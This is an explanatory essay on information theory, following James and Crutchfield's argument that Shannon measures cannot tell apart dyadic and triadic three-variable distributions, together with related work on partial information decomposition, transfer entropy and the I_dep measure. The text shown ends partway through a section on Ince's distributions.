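# James and Crutchfield on multivariate dependence beyond Shannon information

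## Measuring dependence among several variables, up to 2016

Information theory measures, in bits, how strongly variables depend on one another. Claude Shannon set it out in 1948 for communication, where the basic case is one sender and one receiver, and it works very well for two variables. Scientists now also use it to study brains, gene networks and markets, where many variables interact at once and the measurements are harder to interpret.

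In *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016), Ryan James and James Crutchfield of the Complexity Sciences Center at the University of California, Davis, built two probability distributions over three variables. One is built from pairwise dependencies and the other from three-way dependencies, but every standard Shannon measure has the same value for both.

### Entropy, mutual information and co-information

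The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has an entropy of 0. The joint entropy H[X,Y] applies the same formula to pairs of values, so two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits. The conditional entropy H[X|Y] = H[X,Y] − H[Y] is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

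Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I[X:Y] = H[X] + H[Y] − H[X,Y]

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable:

I[X:Y|Z] = H[X|Z] − H[X|Y,Z]

Co-information is the difference between the two:

I[X:Y:Z] = I[X:Y] − I[X:Y|Z]

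Its value does not depend on which of the three variables plays the part of Z.

If a fair coin is tossed once and the result is recorded three times, as X, Y and Z, each variable has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each pair. Therefore I[X:Y] = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Z already determines X, so Y adds no further information about X, and I[X:Y|Z] = 0. The co-information is the difference, +1 bit.

The second case is XOR. Someone tosses two fair coins for X and Y, then sets Z to 0 if they agree and to 1 if they differ. The four outcomes 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 1/4. Any two of the bits fix the third, yet any two are independent: I[X:Y] = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For someone who knows Z, X is still a fair coin until Y comes in and settles it, so I[X:Y|Z] = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The co-information is −1 bit. (This is also how a one-time pad works. With X as the message and Y as the key, the encrypted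 text Z is useless to anyone without the key.)

An information diagram represents the entropies of three variables as three overlapping circles, which divide one another into seven regions. Every Shannon measure of the three variables is a sum or difference of these regions.

| Region | One bit copied three times | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one variable given the other two (three regions) | 0 each | 0 each |
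| Mutual information of two variables given the third (three regions) | 0 each | 1 bit each |
| Co-information (the centre) | +1 bit | −1 bit |
| Sum of all seven, the joint entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The centre region can be negative, unlike the six outer ones, so the diagram does not behave like a diagram of ordinary sets. Removing a third set from the overlap of two others can never enlarge the overlap, but learning Z can create a dependence between X and Y as easily as it can remove one. *(Stumbling Blocks) On the Road to Understanding Multivariate Information Theory*, a page in the manual for dit, the Python package that James and Crutchfield wrote with Christopher Ellison, attributes part of the problem to the fact that, in general, no random variable contains exactly the mutual information of X and Y. In the XOR diagram, the circle for X contains two outer regions of 1 bit each, but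 the entropy of X is only 1 bit, so the centre must be −1 bit.

### Partial information decomposition

The sign of co-information does not reliably distinguish redundancy from synergy, though for years many neuroscientists read positive values as redundancy and negative values as synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, argued that the two can coexist and cancel. (They used interaction information, which for three variables is co-information with the sign reversed.) With four variables, even pure redundancy and pure synergy can have the same sign. Co-information is +1 bit both for four copies of one bit, which are completely redundant, and for four bits of which any three determine the fourth, which are purely synergistic.

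Paul Williams and Randall Beer, at Indiana University, proposed to separate the two. Their partial information decomposition, or PID, treats two of the variables as sources and the third as a target, and splits what the sources carry about the target into four parts: redundancy R, available from either source; unique information U_X and U_Y, available from one source only; and synergy S, available only from both together. With X and Y as sources and Z as target, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

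I[X,Y : Z] = R + U_X + U_Y + S

I[X:Z] = R + U_X

I[Y:Z] = R + U_Y

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which can be computed from the distribution. This leaves three equations in four unknowns, so defining any one of the four parts determines the other three by subtraction.

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I[X:Z|Y] = U_X + S, so conditioning on Y removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. Subtracting this result from the second equation gives a co-information of R − S, which can be near zero even when redundancy and synergy are both substantial.

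If no part is negative, the equations determine the decomposition in the two small cases. XOR has 1 bit of synergy, and the copied bit has 1 bit of redundancy. The equations do not determine the decomposition when X and Y are independent fair bits and the target Z is the pair (X,Y). Each source then carries 1 bit about Z and the two together carry 2, so the equations reduce to U_X = U_Y = 1 − R and S = R, which allow any R between 0 and 1 bit.

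Williams and Beer filled the gap with a redundancy measure called I_min. For each outcome z of the target, it asks how much a source reduces the surprise of z on average, surprise being log₂ 1/p(z). It takes the smaller of the two sources' reductions, then averages over outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(z) min{ I(Z=z; X), I(Z=z; Y) }

In the copying example, every outcome has probability 1/4, a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing either X or Y alone raises the probability to 1/2 and cuts the surprise to 1 bit. The smaller reduction is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, so I_min assigns 1 bit of redundancy to two independent coins. The equations then imply that the remaining bit is synergy and that there is no unique information.

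Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, identified the fault in I_min, which is that it compares only the amounts by which X and Y reduce the surprise. Those amounts are equal, but X reveals the first half of Z and Y reveals the second. They proposed an extra requirement, the identity axiom, under which redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is a copy of both. Here that mutual information is zero. Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018) quote a blunter form of the intuition, "the wires don't even touch", in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*.

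The identity axiom is intuitive, but Johannes Rauh and colleagues proved that with more than two sources, no measure can satisfy both it and Williams and Beer's own axioms while keeping every part non-negative. Some later measures drop the identity axiom, and one of them, by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier, again gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the copying example. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best. James and Crutchfield developed one of them with Jeffrey Emenheiser.

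### Maximum-entropy distributions

Another way to test whether a dependency is pairwise or three-way doesn't require dividing the variables into sources and a target. It starts with a distribution over X, Y and Z and keeps only some of its marginals, such as the joint probability tables for the three pairs. Usually many distributions over all three variables share those marginals. The maximum-entropy distribution is the one with the most entropy, and it contains only the dependence that the chosen marginals require.

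Connected information at level k, a measure due to Elad Schneidman and colleagues, is the drop in maximum entropy when the fixed marginals grow from groups of k−1 variables to groups of k. In XOR, each pair of bits is distributed like two independent fair coins, so the maximum-entropy distribution with those pairwise marginals is three independent coins, with 3 bits of entropy. Fixing the joint distribution of all three variables lowers this to XOR's 2 bits. XOR therefore has 1 bit of connected information at the third level and none at the second. For the copied bit, the pairwise marginals already force all three variables to be equal, so all 2 bits of its connected information are at the second level.

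So far this agrees with the sign of the co-information, but it need not. Let X and Y be two fair coins and Z their logical AND, which is 1 only when both are 1. The pairwise tables rule out Z = 1 whenever X or Y is 0, which leaves AND as the only distribution that fits them. Yet the co-information is about −0.19 bits, which on its own would suggest a mild case of XOR. A negative co-information can therefore come from pairwise constraints alone, as noted in dit's manual.

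### The 2016 critique of transfer entropy

Before the paper on the two distributions, James and Crutchfield had run into the same difficulty in a measure that many people were using on real data. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is meant to measure how much information flows from one time series to another. With only the latest value of each series in play, it is

T[X→Y] = I[X_now : Y_next | Y_now]

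An older measure, the mutual information between X_now and Y_next, also includes information the two series share through a common history. Schreiber conditioned on Y's past to remove this shared information.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, tested the idea on XOR. Let X be a fresh fair coin at every step, and let Y's next value be the XOR of the current X and the current Y. The variables X_now, Y_now and Y_next then have exactly the XOR distribution worked out above. Someone who knows only Y_now is wholly uncertain about Y_next, and someone who also knows X_now is certain of it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Yet neither X_now nor Y_now alone helps predict Y_next, since each has zero mutual information with it. The two variables provide the bit only jointly, but the formula attributes all of it to X.

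If the XOR instead determines a third series, transfer entropy understates the influence. When Z_next is the XOR of X_now and Y_now, the transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both zero, although X and Y together determine Z completely.

James and colleagues concluded that transfer entropy can overestimate flow and underestimate influence, and that it should not be interpreted as the amount of information moving from one place to another. This is because, as the PID equations show, conditioning on Y's past removes the information X shares with it but adds the information that X and Y's past provide only in combination. They also objected to researchers' habit of computing transfer entropy pair by pair and drawing the results as a network of arrows, because such a network cannot represent a dependency among three variables.

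The arithmetic is not in dispute, but much of the point was not new. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, had already split transfer entropy into a unique part and a synergistic part. One of their examples is the same XOR process with the names of the series swapped. They classified the whole bit transferred in it as state-dependent transfer, because the effect of the source depends on the current state of the target. Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, had complained that people often fail to distinguish the two concepts in their title. The 2016 paper mainly added the conclusion that the word "flow" is itself misleading.

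Some researchers kept using transfer entropy. *Hidden Structures of Information Transport Underlying Spiral Wave Dynamics* (2016) cites the critique but holds that the measure is still reliable for the equations it studies, which model excitable tissue. The closest thing to a published reply is *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019), which accepts the examples but attributes the problem to Shannon's mutual information, a measure built for two variables, rather than to Schreiber's formula. For all 16 logic gates with two inputs and one output, the paper compares the output's entropy with the sum of the transfer entropies from the inputs. The sum falls short by the full 1 bit for XOR and its negation and by 0.19 bits for eight gates of the AND and OR type, and it matches the output's entropy for the other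 six. In small artificial brains evolved to detect motion or locate sounds, transfer entropy missed some real connections and suggested some false ones, and how much it erred depended heavily on the task.

A sharper defence appears in the referees' reports that *Entropy* published alongside Tehrani-Saleh and Adami. One anonymous reviewer objected that neuroscientists had long known pairwise transfer entropy to be inadequate alone, and that they combine it with versions that condition on the other sources. By the chain rule, the terms then add up to all the information that the sources give about the target. This holds in the three-series XOR, where 0 bits from X plus 1 bit from Y given X makes the full 1 bit. Taking Y first instead gives 0 bits from Y and 1 bit from X given Y, so the total is right in either order, but the credit goes to whichever source comes second. The reviewer proposed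 crediting the sources as a set, which concedes a good part of the critique.

James and Crutchfield's follow-up, *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018), replaces the single flow with three: intrinsic flow (from X's past alone), shared flow (available from either past) and synergistic flow (from both pasts only in combination). It measures intrinsic flow by intrinsic mutual information, a quantity from cryptography defined as the lowest value of I[X_now : Y_next | Y_now] over all ways of garbling Y_now. In the XOR process, garbling Y_now completely brings this value to zero, so the intrinsic flow is zero and the whole bit counts as synergistic.

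Pietro De Lellis, Manuel Ruiz Marín and Maurizio Porfiri tested this alternative, the intrinsic measure, on a model of leaders and followers. It produced more false positives than transfer entropy, according to NYU's *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics*, a news item on their work. In a revision dated October 2026, James and colleagues accept the finding and recommend using transfer entropy to test whether there is any flow and the intrinsic measure to quantify its strength. When applied to daily price moves from 2000 to 2008, this combined method detects intrinsic flow from the S&P 500 index to 80 of 252 stocks, and from no stock to the index.

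## Two distributions that Shannon measures cannot tell apart, 2016 to 2017

In a September 2016 preprint and an October 2017 article in *Entropy*, James and Crutchfield extended their criticism of transfer entropy to Shannon measures in general. They based their argument on two distributions small enough to check by hand.

### The two tables

Each distribution has three variables, and each variable takes one of four values, 0 to 3. Both have eight outcomes, each with probability 1/8. The right half of each table gives the same values in binary, so X = 2 becomes X₀ = 1 and X₁ = 0.

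The dyadic distribution:

| X | Y | Z | X₀X₁ | Y₀Y₁ | Z₀Z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 01 | 00 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The triadic distribution:

| X | Y | Z | X₀X₁ | Y₀Y₁ | Z₀Z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
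| 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 01 |

The dyadic distribution satisfies three equations, each linking two variables: X₀ = Y₁, Y₀ = Z₁ and Z₀ = X₁. According to the dit manual, one can build it by tossing three coins and assigning each result to a different pair of variables.

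The triadic distribution obeys two rules, each involving all three variables. The second bits are equal, X₁ = Y₁ = Z₁, and the first bits form an XOR, so X₀ + Y₀ + Z₀ is always even. The first bits are independent of the second bits.

Griffith and Koch had already used the triadic distribution, under the name RDNXOR, in *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011), as an example in which a target has both one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. James and Crutchfield added a dyadic distribution with the same entropies.

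### Why the Shannon measures agree

In both tables, each variable takes its four values equally often, so its entropy is 2 bits. Any two variables take eight of the sixteen possible combinations, each with probability 1/8, so every pair has 3 bits. All three together also have 3 bits, because any two of them determine the third. It follows that

I[X:Y] = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit

I[X:Y|Z] = H[X|Z] − H[X|Y,Z] = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

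I[X:Y:Z] = 1 − 1 = 0

and the other pairs give the same values. There is no need to go through further Shannon measures one by one. With three variables, all of them are sums and differences of just seven entropies: three for single variables, three for pairs and one for the whole. These seven agree, so everything computed from them agrees too.

The values agree for different reasons. Shannon measures add up over independent parts, which makes it possible to see where each bit comes from:

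| Part of the distribution | Mutual information of X and Y | The same, given Z | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic: the coin that X and Y share | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dyadic: the other two coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triadic: the copied bit | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Triadic: the XOR | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the dyadic case, X and Y share a coin that has nothing to do with Z, so learning Z doesn't change the dependence between them. In the triadic case, learning Z removes one bit of dependence and creates another. These contribute +1 and −1 to the co-information, which is therefore zero. Some earlier authors had taken a co-information of zero to mean that at least one variable is independent of the others. Klaus Krippendorff had already shown that this is wrong, and both tables are counterexamples, since every variable shares a bit with every other.

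### The measures that separate them

James and Crutchfield applied more than two dozen measures to the pair, and only five gave different values for the two distributions. Many of the others, such as the total correlation (the sum of the single entropies minus the joint entropy), are combinations of regions in the information diagram. Others, such as the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, depend only on the list of probabilities, and both distributions have eight outcomes with probability 1/8 each. A few could in principle have distinguished the two but did not. Wyner's common information, for example, measures how large a hidden variable must be to account for all the dependence among X, Y and Z, and it is 3 bits for both distributions.

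| Measure | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 | 1 bit |
| Intrinsic mutual information | 1 bit | 0 |
| Reduced intrinsic mutual information | 1 bit | 0 |
| Connected information, second and third level | 3 bits and 0 | 2 bits and 1 bit |
| PID | 2 unique bits | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic |

The Gács–Körner common information is easiest to understand as the game in dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*. Three players each see one variable and may not talk. They must all write down the same symbol, and they want that symbol to be as unpredictable as possible. In the triadic case they can all write down the copied bit, which is worth 1 bit. In the dyadic case each coin is visible to only two players, so the three of them can agree on nothing but a constant. (If only two players take part, they get 1 bit in both distributions.)

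Intrinsic mutual information is the minimum of I[X:Y|Z] over all garblings of Z. In its original setting, Alice holds X, Bob holds Y and an eavesdropper, Eve, holds Z. Renner and Wolf, in *New Bounds in Secret-Key Agreement*, describe it as the information that Alice and Bob still share when Eve has chosen her best viewpoint. It is an upper bound on the rate at which they can produce a secret key. In the triadic case, Eve can reduce this information to zero by keeping Z₁ and forgetting Z₀. Keeping Z₁ accounts for the copied bit, and forgetting Z₀ removes the dependence that the XOR would otherwise create. She has to do both, because 1 bit remains if she keeps all of Z or none of it. In the dyadic case, no garbling helps her, since Z never contained the coin that X and Y share.

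The two distributions differ in whether Alice and Bob can agree on a secret key. dit's *Secret Key Agreement* includes the dyadic distribution with different variable names: X = (W, A), Y = (W, B) and Z = (A, B), where W, A and B are independent coin flips. Alice and Bob can use W as a secret key without communicating. In the triadic distribution, they cannot produce a key however much they communicate publicly.

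The reduced version lets Eve have an extra variable U, at a price equal to its entropy:

min over U of ( intrinsic information given Z and U, plus H[U] )

Renner and Wolf introduced the reduced intrinsic information because one extra bit can sometimes lower the intrinsic information by more than one bit. The reduced version always lies between the secret-key rate and the intrinsic information. Those two quantities are equal for each of the two distributions, so the reduced version must have the same value and hardly counts as a separate success.

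Connected information does not depend on an eavesdropper or on a choice of target. With only the single-variable distributions fixed, the maximum entropy is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits in both cases. In the dyadic case, fixing the pairwise tables as well enforces all three rules and leaves three free bits, so the maximum falls to 3 bits, the true entropy. In the triadic case, the pairwise tables force the second bits to be equal, but the first bits are pairwise independent. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore has one copied bit and three free ones, for 4 bits in all. Fixing the full three-way table adds the XOR constraint, which lowers the maximum to 3. The triadic values are the sum of those for a copied bit and an XOR, which Schneidman, Still and colleagues had worked out years earlier in *Network information and connected correlations*.

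For PID, let X and Y be the sources and Z the target. Each source has 1 bit of information about Z and together they have 2, as in the earlier copying example, so the PID equations again do not determine R. The equations are the same for both distributions because their left-hand sides are all Shannon measures, so any difference between the decompositions must come from the definition of redundancy. In the dyadic case, X determines Z₀ and Y determines Z₁, so R should be 0 and each source provides 1 bit of unique information. In the triadic case, both sources contain the copied bit, so R should be 1, and the XOR provides 1 bit of synergy.

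James and Crutchfield obtained these values with BROJA, the 2014 measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, and three other measures gave the same results. The original measure, I_min, assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to both distributions, as it did to the copying example. PID therefore distinguishes the two distributions only with a suitable redundancy measure. Harder and colleagues had found that I_min handles RDNXOR correctly, so its error is confined to the dyadic case.

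### How much the pair proves

The two distributions prove that Shannon measures can assign the same values to different structures, but not that they always do. Co-information, for example, distinguishes a copied bit from an XOR. The order of a dependency can still be computed from the same table of probabilities, using connected information. The 2017 article states that its demonstration covers only Shannon-like measures, and James (2018) cautiously writes in the lecture slides *Measures of Complexity* that such measures "can be insensitive to qualitatively distinct distributions".

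An obvious objection is that splitting each variable into bits removes the puzzle, because the mutual information between X₁ and Y₁, an ordinary Shannon measure, is 1 bit in the triadic case and 0 in the dyadic case. James and Crutchfield reply that finding the right split should not be necessary, since PID reveals the structure without it. The reply has some force, because real data do not come with the right split marked and there can be many to try. Four values can be divided into two equal halves in 3 ways, eight values in 35 ways, and sixteen in 6,435.

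A badly chosen split can also mislead. In the dyadic table, the parities of each variable's two bits always have an even sum, because each coin appears in exactly two of them. The three parities therefore form an XOR in a distribution that is supposed to have none. James and Crutchfield acknowledge that such splits exist and answer that the bits involved also take part in other relationships. Connected information supports their answer, because the pairwise tables already force this XOR and the third level is therefore zero.

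Still, the objection is partly right. Computing the Gács–Körner measure involves finding a suitable function of each variable, and computing the intrinsic measures involves finding a suitable garbling of Z. These are Shannon measures applied to processed variables. Shannon measures fail to distinguish the two distributions when applied directly to the original variables.

The labels "dyadic" and "triadic" are also less stable than they appear in the tables. Schneidman and colleagues found that adding some kinds of noise to an AND gate, which is purely pairwise, produced a three-way component. In a similar calculation in dit's manual, processing each variable of the dyadic distribution separately raises its co-information from 0 to about 0.06 bits.

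### Hiding dependencies among more variables

The same cancellation works with more than three variables. For four, James and Crutchfield start with four bits whose sum is always even. Any three of these are independent, and together they fix the fourth. In the information diagram this parity rule produces −1 in each of the four regions where exactly three variables overlap, +1 in the centre, and +1 in each of the six regions that belong to just two variables. A second distribution, the "dyadic camouflage", has the opposite values in the first five regions and zero in the other six:

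| W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each row again has probability 1/8. If each variable contains both its parity bit and its camouflage symbol, with the parity bits drawn independently of the symbols, the regions where three or four variables overlap cancel to zero, leaving only the six pairwise regions, with 1 bit each. Six coin flips, each shared by a different pair of variables, produce the same diagram. The first distribution still contains the four-way parity rule, which connected information would measure as 1 bit at the fourth level, but no Shannon measure of the four variables reveals it.

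For n variables, the camouflage needs 2^(n−2) symbols per variable and 2^((n−2)(n−1)/2) equally likely outcomes. With n = 3, this gives two symbols and two outcomes, the copied bit of the triadic distribution. The article cites a proof that suitable distributions exist for larger n.

It also makes a mistake about them. According to the 2017 text, any smaller group of the camouflage variables is mutually independent. In the printed table every pair of variables has eight equally likely combinations, so 3 bits of joint entropy, whereas two independent four-valued variables would have 4. The preprint had said only that groups of the same size have equal entropy and that this entropy is as large as possible, which fits the table. The cancellation itself does not depend on the faulty remark. The name "dyadic camouflage" is a little misleading too, because X, Y and Z in this table are the triadic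 distribution with its symbols relabelled. (Their copied bit is 1 when Y is odd, which happens exactly when Z is odd and when X is 1 or 2.)

Dependency diffusion hides a relationship by spreading it over more variables. An XOR on X, Y and Z can be hidden by replacing X with two random bits whose parity is X, and doing the same for Y and Z. The six new bits always have an even sum, but any five of them are independent fair coins, so an analyst who looks at five or fewer finds no dependence. James and Crutchfield conclude that finding such dependencies probably requires searching all partitions of all subsets of the variables, which takes exponential time. They do not prove this, and their example doesn't need such a search, because linear algebra quickly finds a parity rule in noiseless bits. Their conclusion is more convincing for noisy data or for rules that are not parities.

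### What changed between the preprint and the article

The 2016 preprint made stronger claims about causality than the 2017 version. Its abstract concluded that Shannon measures are "inadequate for discovering intrinsic causal relations", a sentence the 2017 version omits. In the preprint, James and Crutchfield also ran ten algorithms for learning Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between variables as arrows that form no loops. All ten returned three unconnected nodes for both distributions. James and Crutchfield called this unsurprising, arguing that no such graph can represent either distribution.

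That explanation is wrong. The dyadic distribution is usually built from a graph of this kind, with three hidden coins as common causes and an arrow from each coin to two of the variables. Even without hidden causes, a graph with arrows from X to Y, from X to Z and from Y to Z places no restriction on the joint distribution, so it can represent both distributions. The unconnected nodes are also odd, because any two of the variables share a full bit. They more likely reflect how the tests were run, perhaps with too little data, than anything about the distributions. It is still true that the three-arrow graph does not distinguish the two distributions, because it is the same for both.

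The article dropped the tests and the claim about graphs. It defines a dependency as any deviation from statistical independence and notes that this differs from the notion used for Bayesian networks. This definition also weakens the objection based on the hidden coins, which give the dyadic distribution a simple causal explanation but leave it pairwise in the statistical sense. The statistical order of a dependency need not match the mechanism behind it. Schneidman and colleagues had shown that purely pairwise interactions can look three-way when a hidden element switches the interaction between other elements.

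The preprint's closing example was also removed. It used the camouflage distribution to criticize Granger causality, a common test of whether one series helps predict another, and suggested that an analyst would conclude that X cannot influence Y. In the printed table, however, X alone provides 1 of Y's 2 bits.

### Why PID was not the answer

PID separates the two distributions, but James and Crutchfield did not accept it in either version of their paper as the extension of Shannon's theory they were calling for, because it requires someone to decide which variables are inputs and which is the output. That choice is natural for neurons responding to a stimulus, but not for three stocks or three genes with no obvious direction between them. For this pair of distributions, the result is the same whichever variable is chosen as the output.

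In the preprint, James and Crutchfield also made a more specific complaint about PID. It classifies one of the triadic distribution's 3 bits of entropy as redundant and one as synergistic, and they asked what the third is. PID does not classify the third bit because it divides only the 2 bits that the sources carry about the target. In the article, they replaced this question with a suggestion that a good enough measure for three sources might yield a symmetric decomposition if all three variables together served as the target. They also changed the flat refusal of 2016 to "As it currently stands, we do not."

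James and Crutchfield do not explain in either version why connected information would be inadequate. It treats all variables alike, separates the two distributions, and had been available since 2003. But it gives only one total for each level, so it can show 3 bits of pairwise dependence without showing which pairs they belong to.

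## Unique information from dependency constraints, and the dit package, 2017 to 2018

James and Crutchfield had rejected PID as the general theory they wanted, but they also tried to improve it. In September 2017 they and Jeffrey Emenheiser, also at Davis, posted a paper proposing a new PID measure, now known as I_dep. The final version is James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*.

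### What was wrong with the existing measures

As before, X and Y are the sources and Z is the target. BROJA defines the unique information of X as the smallest value of I[X:Z|Y] over all distributions with the same XZ and YZ tables as the original. The XY table is free to change, so BROJA's unique information and redundancy do not depend on how the sources are related.

A distribution due to Finn and Lizier, called "pointwise unique", shows why some people object to this. Its four outcomes have probability 1/4 each:

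| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

One source always equals the target Z while the other is 0. Each source provides 1/2 bit of information about Z, but never at the same time as the other. Another distribution has the same XZ and YZ tables, but X and Y are always equal in it. Half the time both match Z, and half the time both are 0, so X adds no information about Z beyond what Y provides. BROJA therefore assigns no unique information, 1/2 bit of redundancy and 1/2 bit of synergy. Critics say that BROJA inflates redundancy by correlating the sources artificially.

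Robin Ince's measure, I_ccs, uses the actual relation between the sources. It works outcome by outcome and counts information as redundant only where both sources change the surprise of the target in the same direction. For the pointwise unique distribution, it gives each source 1/2 bit of unique information and finds no redundancy or synergy. But some terms in its decomposition can be negative, and its redundancy values don't always add when independent systems are combined. According to dit's *Partial Information Decomposition*, I_ccs assigns 1 bit of redundancy to a copied bit and 0.104 bits to an AND gate, but only 0.811 bits to the two together.

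James and colleagues wanted a measure that takes account of the relation between the sources and never produces a negative part.

### The constraint lattice

Their method starts from the maximum-entropy distributions described earlier. For three variables, there are nine ways to choose which marginals to hold fixed, from the three single-variable tables up to the full distribution. These choices form a lattice, ordered by which imply which others. Klaus Krippendorff and Martin Zwick had used similar lattices in systems science. Each node has its own maximum-entropy distribution, and one can compute any measure on it.

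With entropy as the measure, the lattice shows which pairs of variables a dependency belongs to, whereas connected information does not. In the dyadic distribution, fixing each pairwise table lowers the maximum entropy by 1 bit. In the triadic distribution, fixing any two of the tables lowers it by 1 bit per table, and fixing the third has no further effect because X₁ = Y₁ and X₁ = Z₁ already imply Y₁ = Z₁.

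For PID, the relevant measure is the information that the two sources together carry about the target:

| Tables held fixed | I[X,Y:Z] in general | Dyadic | Triadic | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XY, Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XZ, Y | I[X:Z] | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| YZ, X | I[Y:Z] | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| XY, XZ | I[X:Z] | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| XY, YZ | I[Y:Z] | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| XZ, YZ | depends on the case | 2 | 1 | 0.541 |
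| XY, XZ, YZ | depends on the case | 2 | 1 | 0.811 |
| XYZ | true value | 2 | 2 | 0.811 |

I_dep defines the unique information of X as the smallest rise in this quantity when the XZ table joins the constraints. There are four places in the lattice where that can happen. In two of them the rise is I[X:Z], which is never less than the rise from (YZ, X) to (XZ, YZ). So only two terms matter:

U_X = min{ I_a[X,Y:Z] − I[Y:Z], I_b[X,Y:Z] − I[Y:Z] }

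Here I_a is computed with the XZ and YZ tables fixed, and I_b with all three pairwise tables fixed. The usual PID equations then give the other parts.

For the dyadic distribution, both terms are 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Each source has 1 bit of unique information, which leaves no redundancy and no synergy. For the triadic distribution, both terms are 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no unique information. The redundancy is 1 bit, and the remaining bit is synergy. BROJA gives the same values for both distributions, but the two measures differ on the AND gate.

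### The AND gate

In the AND gate, the two coins X and Y together determine Z, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Each coin alone provides 0.311 bits of information about Z.

For the first term, one fixes the XZ and YZ tables and maximizes the entropy. The result is always the distribution in which the sources are independent given the target:

p(x,y,z) = p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z)

When Z = 1, both sources are 1. When Z = 0, which has probability 3/4, each source is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Multiplying these out gives the last column:

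| X | Y | Z | AND | Sources independent given Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The new row, in which both sources are 1 but Z is 0, makes Z uncertain when both sources are 1. This happens a third of the time, and Z is then 1 with probability 3/4, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.811/3 = 0.270 bits. The sources therefore carry 0.811 − 0.270 = 0.541 bits about Z, and the first term is 0.541 − 0.311 = 0.230. The three pairwise tables determine AND completely, so the second term is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5. The minimum is 0.230.

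| AND gate | BROJA | I_ccs | I_dep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique information, each source | 0 | 0.208 | 0.230 |
| Redundancy | 0.311 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Synergy | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.270 |

BROJA finds no unique information because it can again use a distribution in which the two sources are always equal, although the real ones are independent. I_dep also correlates the sources. In the last column of the larger table, they share 0.082 bits of mutual information, which is exactly the redundancy I_dep assigns. James and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is artificial too. For AND, I_dep differs from BROJA only in correlating the sources less strongly, because the smaller term does not use the XY table.

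Redundancy between independent sources is called mechanistic redundancy, and every measure in the comparison gives a positive amount for AND. When the target is a copy of both coins, I_dep gives a redundancy of 0. AND is a function of that copy, so replacing the copy with AND discards information about the target, yet the redundancy rises to 0.082 bits. Any measure that gives 0 for the copy and allows mechanistic redundancy has this problem.

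### Where the relation between the sources matters

A family of distributions adapted from Ince shows the effect of the second term. Z is a fair coin. When Z is 0, both sources, X and Y, are 0. When Z is 1, each source is 1 half the time, and p is the probability that the two agree. Changing p does not change the joint distribution of either source with Z, so BROJA gives no unique information and 0.311 bits of redundancy for every p.

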